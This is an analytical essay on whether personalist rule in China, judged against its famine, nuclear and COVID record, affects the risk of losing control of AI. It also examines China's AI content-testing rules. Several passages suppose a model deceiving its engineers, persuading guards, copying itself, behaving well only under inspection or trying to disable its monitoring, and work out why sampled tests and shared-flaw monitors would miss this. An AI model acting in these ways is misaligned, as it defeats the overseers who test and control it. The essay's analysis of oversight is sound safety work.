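The designers of Chernobyl's reactor had a warning and did almost nothing about it. Under personalist rule, one leader may decide how to respond to such a warning. This could make personalist rule more dangerous than party-based rule, because fewer people can say no to the leader and he tends to choose advisers for their loyalty. A leader whom nobody can remove may also face no penalty for a mistake.

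Colleagues who can disagree with a leader can make a group's decisions more accurate. China's Politburo Standing Committee has seven members. Suppose each would judge correctly 70 per cent of the time whether an AI project was safe, independently of the others. A majority vote would then be right about 87 per cent of the time. If the other six just agree with the leader, the committee is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as the leader alone.

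### Growth after a leader's death

Changes in economic growth after autocrats' deaths suggest how much one leader can matter. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) compared growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 leaders from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths was essentially random, whereas countries often replace leaders because the economy is doing badly.

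They calculated a ratio, *J*, which compares the variance of growth changes around leaders' deaths with the variance that ordinary ups and downs would produce. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and it was 1.312. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 0.060. If a leader's quality says nothing about his successor's, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds roughly

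0.060 × √((1.312 − 1)/5) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats alone, *J* was 1.621 and the effect was 2.1 points. The lack of an effect in democracies is less certain, because the sample included only about 22 democratic leaders.

Among the autocrats, the effect was strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes with them. This offers only limited reassurance about China, because a ruling party evidently can't always restrain its leader. Mao Zedong led one, yet he is one of the most dramatic cases in the data. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under him and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards.

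### Wars and nuclear weapons

Halting an AI system might take a single decision, so it is more like starting a military conflict than like growth, which results from countless decisions. Jessica Weeks studied how autocracies start conflicts in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She argued that in some autocracies, insiders can punish a leader for a foolish war. She found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent than democracies. In personalist regimes, no reliable mechanism restrains or removes a belligerent leader, and the way people rise to power favours those who are readier to use force.

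Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, asked which regimes try to build nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had mostly compared democracies with autocracies and found little difference. Way and Weeks separated personalist regimes from other autocracies, using questions such as whether access to high office depended on the leader's favour and whether the politburo simply approved the leader's decisions. They counted the regimes of Mao and Stalin as personalist, although the standard classification treats both as single-party.

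Way and Weeks found that between 1946 and 2009, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 or 7 per cent of their years in power, depending on whose dates they used. The figure for all other regimes was 2.7 or 2.1 per cent. The difference remained after they allowed for the number of neighbouring countries, military resources and wealth. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so a handful of cases have a large effect on the results.

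Way and Weeks think personalist leaders seek nuclear weapons partly to protect their regimes from foreign intervention. This is a problem for the regime-fear argument, because in their account the fear of losing power led rulers to pursue a dangerous technology. A ruler might be warier of AI, since it could have goals of its own and a nuclear weapon has none. But if he thinks foreigners are the greater threat to his regime, he may see AI as protection, much as earlier rulers saw the bomb.

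Personalist leaders can start a nuclear programme easily because few people can object, but they are worse at finishing one because their weak bureaucracies struggle to run a large industrial project. McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, describes this as the "personalist paradox", a term from the political scientists Narang and Sagan.

Jacques Hymans wrote about these failures in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, which McAllister, Chase and colleagues debated with him in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013). All seven states that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Since 1970, only three of ten attempts had succeeded, and the average time had risen to 17 years. Hymans blames bad management. He argues that scientists do well when leaders give them resources and control over their own work, but that leaders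 without strong institutions around them tend to interfere.

Iraq shows how badly informed such a leader can be. In 1985 Saddam Hussein's nuclear scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him, according to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016). When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam put Kamil in charge of the programme. In autumn 1990 Kamil falsely told him that Iraq was on the threshold of having a bomb. Saddam had realised that his scientists were selective in what they told him, but his attempts to fix the problem had mixed results.

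Interference by leaders doesn't fully explain why some nuclear programs fail. Gaurav Kampani, one of Hymans's reviewers, points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, and they still made little progress. Mao interfered more, yet China built a bomb. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, says the Soviet project under Stalin was the second most efficient in history. Braut-Hegghammer notes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that personalist leaders vary in how much they undermine the state. In Libya, for example, the cooling pipes of a research reactor clogged with sand. A China that led the world in AI would be far more like Stalin's Soviet Union, where one man dominated a highly developed bureaucracy, than like Libya.

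Mismanagement left Libya's nuclear weapons program with centrifuges that didn't work and were therefore harmless. But a badly managed AI project could produce a very capable system with poor safeguards, because a leader can see what a system does for him much more easily than he can see whether it is aligned.

### The Great Leap Forward

The worst disaster of personalist rule began in 1958, when Mao set out to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The party doubled the year's steel target to 10.7 million tonnes, merged farms into huge communes, and sent millions of farmers to work on building sites and at backyard furnaces.

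Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later official statistics put it at about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, and the state took about 40 per cent of it, up from a quarter in 1957. The state also exported more than 4 million tonnes that year. Estimates of deaths in the countryside range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

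Some provinces suffered much more than others, partly because their leaders had more to gain by pleasing their superiors. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked just below. Alternate members had a great deal to gain from promotion, while full members had little hope of rising into the Politburo. Provinces under alternate members took about 3 per cent more excess grain and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people.

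Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found something stranger. Rural areas kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and more people died in the regions that produced more grain per person. They blame the procurement rules. The state fixed quotas according to how much it expected each region to produce, took a larger share from productive regions, and did not adjust when the harvest failed. An invented example shows the effect, assuming that each person needs 60 units of grain:

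| Grain per person | Poor region | Rich region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 160 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 30 | 90 |
| Actual harvest, 10% lower | 90 | 144 |
| Left to eat | 60 | 54 |

The poor region has just enough food and the rich one goes hungry, even though nobody in this example has lied. Inflated reports would make things worse by raising the quotas, but a rigid rule can kill people without them. A state also doesn't need a personalist leader to adopt such a rule.

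Mao also had a chance to correct the policy. At a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Leap. Mao had the letter circulated, dismissed Peng, and launched a campaign against officials who shared his doubts. The Leap regained momentum, and 1960 was the deadliest year. The party did not retreat seriously until the end of 1960. Mao lost some influence over economic policy for a while but remained party chairman until he died in 1976.

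The dictator's information problem explains the harvest reports but not Mao's response to Peng's letter, which he received but did not believe. By punishing Peng, Mao made honest reports rarer when he most needed them.

### Lysenko and zero-COVID

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired during their lives. In August 1948 he told the Soviet agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had personally edited. Universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics, and the field did not recover until the mid-1960s. China borrowed some of Lysenko's ideas during the Great Leap Forward, including planting seedlings so close together that they choked one another.

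Soviet physicists fared better. In 1949 ideologues were preparing a similar attack on relativity and quantum mechanics, but the authorities cancelled the conference that was to launch it. According to a well-known story, the head of the bomb project had warned that the bomb could not be built without those theories. For the same reason, a ruler who wants powerful AI would probably protect the engineers who make it more capable. He might not protect alignment researchers, because what he would lose without them would be harder to see.

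China's zero-COVID policy is a more recent example of leaders overriding expert advice. Victor Shih told Patel that experts had advised the leadership that American mRNA vaccines were better than Chinese ones. The government believed them but sold only domestic vaccines, to help China's drug companies. Shih thinks the decision not to buy very large amounts of the antiviral Paxlovid may also have been political.

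When Patel called zero-COVID reckless, Shih replied that it was conservative, because Xi had kept lockdowns for longer than necessary. The way the policy ended is harder to call conservative. After protests in several cities in late November 2022, the government dropped most restrictions on 7 December, at the start of winter. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government reported about 60,000 COVID deaths over the next five weeks, but counted only those in hospitals. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Hong Xiao and colleagues, 2023) estimates 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months, using a rough method based on internet searches and obituaries from three universities.

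The exit shows that a centralised government can abandon a failing policy within days, although this one had spent nearly three years without preparing to do so.

### Xi's power and his advisers

Xi has much more power than his recent predecessors. Shih says that Politburo members used to have some autonomy in their own areas, but that Xi now purges those who are slow to carry out his wishes. The answer to some of Way and Weeks's questions about personalist rule would therefore be yes for China today, especially the ones about the leader's favour and the rubber-stamp politburo. Shih also suspects that Xi trusts some officials because they are not very good and depend on him. His example is He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of finance, whom Shih associates with a vast property bubble in the city of Tianjin.

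But Xi uses experts very differently from Mao. Shih says Xi spends about 270 days a year in policy meetings. Scholars who lecture to the Politburo have told Shih that the leaders' questions afterwards are genuine and unscripted. Shih thinks Ding Xuexiang, who oversees technology policy, is one of the better people in the leadership to be in charge of AI. He also doesn't consider Xi reckless, and notes that in 12 years in power Xi had not taken a big gamble on Taiwan.

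Expert advice does not always settle decisions, though. According to Shih, interest groups close to the leadership know it listens to experts, so they bring in experts who favour their side. Xi then gets conflicting advice and has to make "some kind of gut call". At other times, leaders accept that the experts are right but ignore them for political reasons. Much of this is one scholar's judgement, based partly on conversations that others cannot check, though Shih sees both strengths and weaknesses in the system.

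Concentrated power also makes succession a problem. Shih knew of no plan for replacing Xi. He expected at least a financial crisis if Xi died suddenly, because the officials who block large transfers of money abroad do it out of fear that someone in Beijing will notice if they don't. Officials who could switch off an AI system might also be unsure whose orders to follow.

### What one decider can do well

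A powerful patron can protect scientists' work. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's nuclear weapons project, shielded his scientists from the political interference that was common under Mao. The Carnegie Endowment's review of Hymans's book credits Mao's strong backing and Nie's freedom to manage for a successful test after about five years. But Mao's enthusiasm was also a danger. Hymans thinks the project did best when the faction around Liu Shaoqi, which favoured more regular administration, was dominant. A Chinese official with Nie's skills and Xi's trust could protect an alignment team in the same way, as long as that trust lasted.

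A single leader can also give up a dangerous technology. Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 without having to persuade a legislature. But the programme had failed for three decades, so he gave up very little. A leader who halted a promising AI system would give up much more.

Democracies also leave some grave decisions to one person. The US president can order the launch of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet, because there might be only minutes to respond to an attack. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but nobody has a formal veto. Jones and Olken found that democratic leaders don't noticeably affect growth, but this is little reassurance about launch orders, because they depend on far fewer institutions than growth does. Power in American AI companies can be similarly concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance,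 controls most of the votes at Meta.

### A promising system under suspicion

Suppose the head of a Chinese state project tells Xi that its new model could put the country years ahead, while a few engineers suspect that the model is deceiving them. If Xi already distrusts the model, personalist rule makes it easy for him to order a halt, because no minister would overrule him and no company could get around the order by lobbying.

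The engineers would find it much harder to stop the project if Xi had already committed himself to it, because they would be telling a leader that he had made a mistake, as Peng did. The project's managers could find respectable experts to explain away the odd behaviour, and the evidence might be so ambiguous that Xi would have to rely on instinct. His record is mixed. Zero-COVID suggests that he will accept enormous losses to avoid a danger he takes seriously, but his choice of vaccines suggests that he will back a national champion against expert advice, and a world-leading Chinese model would be a more important champion than any vaccine maker.

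A collective leadership might also continue, particularly in a close race. But its members could ask for a second opinion without risking their careers, and the leader would have more reason to fear the consequences of being wrong. The chief executive of an American company might be just as committed to the model and have equally loyal colleagues, but a board, a regulator or a court could still intervene if it knew about the problem and understood it.

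Xi could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance that certain test results would halt any project automatically. Rigid rules were deadly in the famine because they required the state to keep taking grain when the harvest failed, but this rule would stop a project when a test failed. Engineers also wouldn't have to contradict him. He could still override the rule, and his successor could abolish it.

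## China's record with nuclear weapons

Mao rejected warnings about the Great Leap Forward, but he was much more restrained about nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. For decades afterwards it had only a small arsenal, although its two main enemies had thousands of warheads each. China's nuclear history is the longest record of how the party's leaders handle a technology that could destroy them.

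### What China held back

On the day of the test, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. India is the only other country with a no-first-use policy, and its policy has conditions, according to *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* by the American think tank CSIS. Nobody can enforce China's pledge. Chinese officials have also said privately that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a Federation of American Scientists estimate by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026).

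The arsenal grew very slowly. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), cite estimates of about 75 warheads a decade after the first test and about 150 in 1985. By then, Britain and France each had roughly twice as many, and the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger. China's weapons were easy to destroy. Crews had to roll most of the missiles out of caves, raise them and fuel them before launch, and China had no system to warn them of an incoming attack.

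China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and it still stores nearly all of them this way. A missile unit cannot start a nuclear war by mistake or on its own initiative, because other troops have to bring it the warheads first.

Only the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can order a launch. Analysts describe six stages of alert. Missile base commanders receive authority to launch at the fourth stage, but must still wait for a formal order from the commission.

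### Why the arsenal stayed small

One explanation is that China's leaders thought a few weapons were enough. Fravel and Medeiros found that both Mao and Deng Xiaoping, who led China after him, saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter nuclear attack and resist blackmail, not to win wars. They believed in what Fravel and Medeiros call assured retaliation, the idea that an enemy will not attack if even a few weapons would survive to strike back. Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that "to have a few is just fine".

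Jeffrey Lewis, in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), likewise argues that Chinese leaders thought deterrence depended little on the size or readiness of their forces. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this belief from the small size of the arsenal, which would make it circular to explain that size by the belief. They relied instead on leaders' speeches and memoirs, but most of these come from official collections, and in them no leader explains why a few warheads would suffice.

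Another explanation is that China couldn't build more. It was poor, and during the Cultural Revolution its military research almost stopped. The Academy of Military Sciences lost 70 per cent of its authorised staff. China had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington until the early 1980s, and its only missile submarine had made no deterrent patrols by the mid-1990s.

The party may also have been afraid of its own army. In October 1969, when China feared a Soviet attack, the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces, including nuclear missile units, on alert, reportedly without asking Mao first. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' summary of Lewis's book describes a Chinese arsenal large enough to deter an attack but small enough to keep under control. If leaders limited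 the arsenal to keep control of it, they behaved like the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model, who keeps his army weaker than the country's defence requires. This explanation would best support the regime-fear argument.

The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Reason for restraint | When the arsenal should grow | Unused capacity before then |
|---|---|---|
| A few weapons suffice | When enemies can destroy or intercept them | Yes |
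| Poverty and weak technology | When China becomes richer and more skilled | No |
| Fear of the army | When leaders trust commanders more or have better controls | Yes |

China did not use all of its capacity to build nuclear weapons. Fravel and Medeiros note that it had enough fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that warheads need, for a larger arsenal. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China has been able to put several warheads on one missile since the early 1980s but did not do so until 2014.

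The best evidence for the first explanation is that Deng told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to strike back. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China did stop building missiles and producing fissile material in the 1980s, when its missiles could hit Soviet cities. Because Deng described the policy beforehand, it can't have been invented later to explain why China stopped.

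Technical weakness still explains part of the record. Leaders who wanted weapons that could survive an attack would probably not have chosen missiles that took so long to fuel if they could have built better ones.

It is harder to tell whether leaders also feared their army. Storing warheads apart from missiles suggests that they did, but it also fits the no-first-use pledge, because a country that plans only to strike second does not need to launch quickly. Party records of leaders rejecting a larger arsenal because of the risk of mutiny would settle the question, but none are public, and a leader would be unlikely to admit in a speech that he distrusted his generals. Submarines offer another test. A leader who feared mutiny should arm them last, because a captain on patrol has to take the warheads with him. Some American officials have told Kristensen and Korda privately that Chinese submarines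 may now carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it.

### The build-up since 2019

Zhang puts China's arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 today. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists also estimate about 620, but their estimates are not independent because Kristensen and Korda worked on both. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) put the number in the low 600s through 2024 and forecast more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400.

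Reaching 1,000 warheads by 2030 would require China to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. American forecasts have been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

The silos are easier to count because satellites can photograph them. China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. It is building 30 more in the mountains for liquid-fuel missiles. The US Department of Defense thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos with missiles. There is no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads.

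China also seems to be preparing to launch on warning, that is, to fire its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In a 2021 exercise, a battalion was told that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a change of policy, since China could use the same equipment to protect its missiles and strike back later.

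### What the build-up does to the explanations

Zhang argues that China's leaders still want only a reliable ability to strike back, but against a more dangerous enemy. By his account, they came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and they worried that it could destroy most of their missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. Suppose China wants ten warheads to reach their targets. If a fraction *s* would survive an attack and a fraction *p* of those would get past missile defences, it needs

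*N* = 10/(*s* × *p*)

If half the warheads survive and all of those get through, China needs 20. If only a tenth survive and a fifth of those get through, it needs 500. The same belief can therefore lead to a very small arsenal or a fairly large one.

This defends the first explanation but also makes it hard to refute, because China has never said how large its "minimum" arsenal is. Small warheads would be harder for that explanation to account for. The US Department of Defense believes China is probably developing weapons of less than 10 kilotons, to make limited strikes on military targets and control escalation. If so, some Chinese planners want more than the ability to retaliate against a few cities, though this is a rival military's assessment.

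Greater wealth made it easier to build hundreds of silos. But Zhang notes that the new force uses warhead designs China had completed by 1996, so a lack of suitable designs did not hold China back. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) suggested that leaders had higher priorities while they saw no immediate threat.

The build-up counts most against the idea that leaders were afraid of their army. To launch on warning, China would have to keep warheads on its missiles and rely on officers to act correctly within minutes. Xi has expanded the missile force even though he has had good reason to distrust the people running it. Corruption left some silos with lids that did not work properly. Officials also did not always tell the leadership the truth, even though this is the most closely controlled part of the Chinese state. In March 2024 He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission,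 complained of false reports to its leaders, and a year later the authorities reportedly detained him.

Fear may still affect who holds the warheads. SIPRI estimates that China has deployed perhaps 34 of its 620 warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would normally hand warheads to the military while he is purging its commanders. The AI equivalent would be a party that builds the most powerful system it can and then strictly limits who may run it. Those limits could prevent theft and rebellion, but they would do less to stop the party from building a misaligned system.

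### Less cautious episodes

On 27 October 1966, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead from its base near Jiuquan, and the warhead exploded almost 900 kilometres away at the Lop Nor test site. The missile flew over Chinese territory, where a failure could have killed people. Engineers had first tested the missile with dummy warheads, but they were working in the early months of the Cultural Revolution. The Soviet Union had flown a live warhead over its own territory in 1956, and the United States tested one over the Pacific in 1962.

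Competition also led China to skip precautions. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before the proof test, according to Zhang.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, describes Mao as almost casual about the prospect of nuclear war and eager for more countries to have the bomb, though it says Chinese policy became more sober over time. Mao evidently kept his arsenal small for reasons other than fear of nuclear war.

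A later problem is overconfidence. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019) found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, but are confident that a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear. Their doubt encourages restraint with nuclear weapons, but their confidence could make leaders too willing to risk a conventional war. Leaders who were sure they could shut down a dangerous AI system at any time might similarly take too many risks with it.

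### False alarms and human control

The American and Soviet records include several frightening mistakes. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, although he could not be certain. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

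The United States also had accidents with its nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the United States then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

China has no known record of similar false alarms, but for decades it had no warning system that could produce them. It also seldom put its bombers on alert. In December 1971, however, a Chinese pilot on a test flight found that his hydrogen bomb would not release, and he had to land with it still attached. The public did not learn of this for many years, so other accidents may remain secret.

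If China adopted a policy of launching on warning, it would risk launching because of a false alarm. Kristensen and Korda think it is building a system like the American and Russian ones, in which satellites and radars must both detect an attack. If the satellites and the radars each gave ten false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes, and the alarms were independent, they would overlap only about once in 260 years. But a fault in the computers that combine the signals, like the American faults in 1979 and 1980, could make both seem to report an attack. Two AI monitors that shared a flaw could also fail together, so they would offer less protection than expected.

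On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Department of Defense, this is the only step on nuclear risk reduction that China has been willing to take, either with the United States or among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It was an easy promise for Xi, since the Chinese Communist Party had never wanted to give up control over launches. The statement included no way to verify compliance and did not rule out AI in the systems that advise whoever decides on a launch. A leader with only a few minutes to respond to an attack might have little choice but to rely on those systems.

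### How far the comparison with AI goes

China's leaders gave up little by keeping their nuclear arsenal small, as long as they believed that a few weapons were enough. Nobody has identified a similar point at which a country has enough AI. A more capable system might give its owner better weapons, faster research and higher economic growth, so a leader who was content with a small arsenal might not accept having weaker AI than other countries.

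A warhead also keeps most of its value in storage, because it can deter an enemy from there. An AI system is useful only when it is running, so locking it away would reduce the risk but give up nearly all the benefit.

China's nuclear safeguards protect against disloyal commanders, mistaken orders and foreign attack. These threats all involve people, because nuclear weapons don't act by themselves. An AI system might persuade its guards to release it, copy itself to other computers or behave well only during inspections. Even excellent control over China's generals would therefore not show that the party could control a misaligned system.

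The economic pressures on nuclear weapons and AI also differ. The state owned China's nuclear weapons programme, and there was no civilian demand for warheads. Many businesses and local governments want AI, and anyone can download China's open-weight models. Nuclear power is a closer economic comparison because it is in everyday commercial use, and Chernobyl shows what can happen when the need for output competes with safety.

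China never led in nuclear weapons, which is perhaps the greatest difficulty with this comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union did, and their stockpiles peaked at about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads. A democracy and an autocracy therefore both built far more than deterrence seemed to need. China's record covers only how it behaved when it was far behind and how it responded when a stronger rival seemed to threaten its forces, so it isn't evidence of whether China would slow down if it were ahead.

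Some of China's methods could still work for AI. The party could have one organisation build a powerful model and another guard its parameters, and require approval from both before anyone ran it. Chinese officials have decades of experience with such arrangements. But these arrangements can weaken when speed becomes important. Early in the Cold War, a civilian agency held America's nuclear weapons, and it gradually handed them to the armed forces as the demand for readiness grew. China's move towards launching on warning creates the same pressure to put warheads on missiles in peacetime.

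## Chinese rules on the political content of AI models

China publishes its rules for AI models, which makes them much easier to study than its safeguards for warheads. The political-content rules, which are legal requirements on what AI models may say about politics, are the best developed. They could make loss of control less likely if complying with them teaches developers and officials how to control AI in general, or more likely if they take attention away from other dangers.

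### From the Interim Measures to the rules of 2026

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect that August. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Article 4 requires anyone who offers generative AI to the public to uphold the Core Socialist Values, a Communist Party list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or spreads false and harmful information. It also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

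An earlier draft of the rules required both training data and model outputs to be "true and accurate", a requirement the Carnegie Endowment called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final text requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This makes sense for censorship, since a model the public can't use won't influence public opinion. But it leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a dangerous system might escape before anyone releases it.

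In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turned these general duties into specific tests. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, lists 31 risks. Eight, including subversion, terrorism and pornography, are listed as violations of socialist values. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine. In another clause, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these abilities.

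The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), omits the clause on deception and self-copying. The drafters had already removed it from the draft standard, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard in 2025, and it took effect that November. It keeps the 31 risks and the main pass marks, and adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The standard is officially "recommended", but according to the newsletter, companies have to follow it in practice to register a service.

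The rules of 2026 cover narrower subjects. Measures on AI companions took effect in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert, they include further content prohibitions. A University of Cologne blog reports that companies must carry out a security assessment when they launch a companion service, when they make major technical changes, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

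A less prominent regulation from April 2026 may matter more for loss of control. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The regulation could cover research that the Interim Measures leave out. But a company's own committee may do the first review, and when the regulation came out, official institutes were still planning the standards for assessing risks.

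### How a company complies

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China first checks the training data. It samples each website or other source and rejects any where more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it samples them again, then filters them all using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and human spot checks. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality.

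The company then has to pass several tests. These are the minimum figures in the national standard:

| What the company tests | Material it must prepare | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | Filtered data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | At least 10,000 keywords, plus classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
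| The model's answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions it must refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it must answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops companies from making a model refuse every sensitive question. The subjects the model must answer questions about include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to talk about politics without saying anything forbidden, which is much harder than avoiding a list of words.

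The company may assess its model in-house or pay someone else to do it. Under TC260-003, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company also hands over its keyword lists and test questions. Hogue-Spears reports in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that 346 services had filed by April 2025. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the CAC announced another 73 in the last two months of that year. Public services that do not file risk being removed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

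After launch, the company monitors what users type and suspends those who keep entering forbidden material. It updates the keywords at least weekly and the test questions at least monthly. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop the model from generating it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and they can suspend the service.

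A company that writes, samples and marks its own test has a reason to make it easy, much as Chinese provinces had a reason to keep reported accident deaths below their ceilings. The CAC can check the questions for gaps, but it would have more trouble finding out how many other sets the company tried first.

### What a 90 per cent pass mark can detect

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to 3 per cent of questions. In a test of 1,000 questions, it passes if it gives no more than 100 forbidden answers. It will give 30 on average, and if the answers are independent, the standard deviation is

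√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4

The model would fail only if it gave at least 101 forbidden answers, which is about 13 standard deviations above its average, so it is almost certain to pass. Even a model that gives forbidden answers 9 per cent of the time would pass about seven times in eight.

This is a reasonable way to measure a model's average output, but a poor way to find a rare and dangerous act. Suppose another model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that it never tries during 1,000 test tasks is

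0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the model did try once during the test, it would still score 99.9 per cent and pass. In a service that handles a million tasks a day, it would try about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one attempt, and many more if the model usually recognised tests and behaved well during them. The official test would also be unlikely to reveal the problem because it examines the content a model generates, not what an AI agent does with its access to a computer.

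Raising the pass mark to 99 per cent wouldn't help much, because a test for loss of control has to treat one serious incident as a reason to stop and investigate. The Chinese test counts an insult about someone's home region the same as a call to overthrow the state.

The test applies to the model's raw answers, and companies add filters afterwards. If a filter independently blocked 95 per cent of the forbidden answers, the first model's failure rate would fall from 3 per cent to 0.15 per cent. Layers of protection can also help against misaligned AI if they don't share a flaw.

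### Useful practice or a distraction

In the Carnegie article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and that privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have been secondary. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes information control as the government's top priority, with lighter upfront requirements for other risks.

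China's rules on political content could also help the government regulate catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment describes the CAC's algorithm registry as "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later regulation easier to build. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, but they think the government could extend the system of assessments, monitoring and rapid response to more severe threats. Hogue-Spears argues that adding tests of dangerous capabilities to the security assessment would need only new standards, not a new legal theory.

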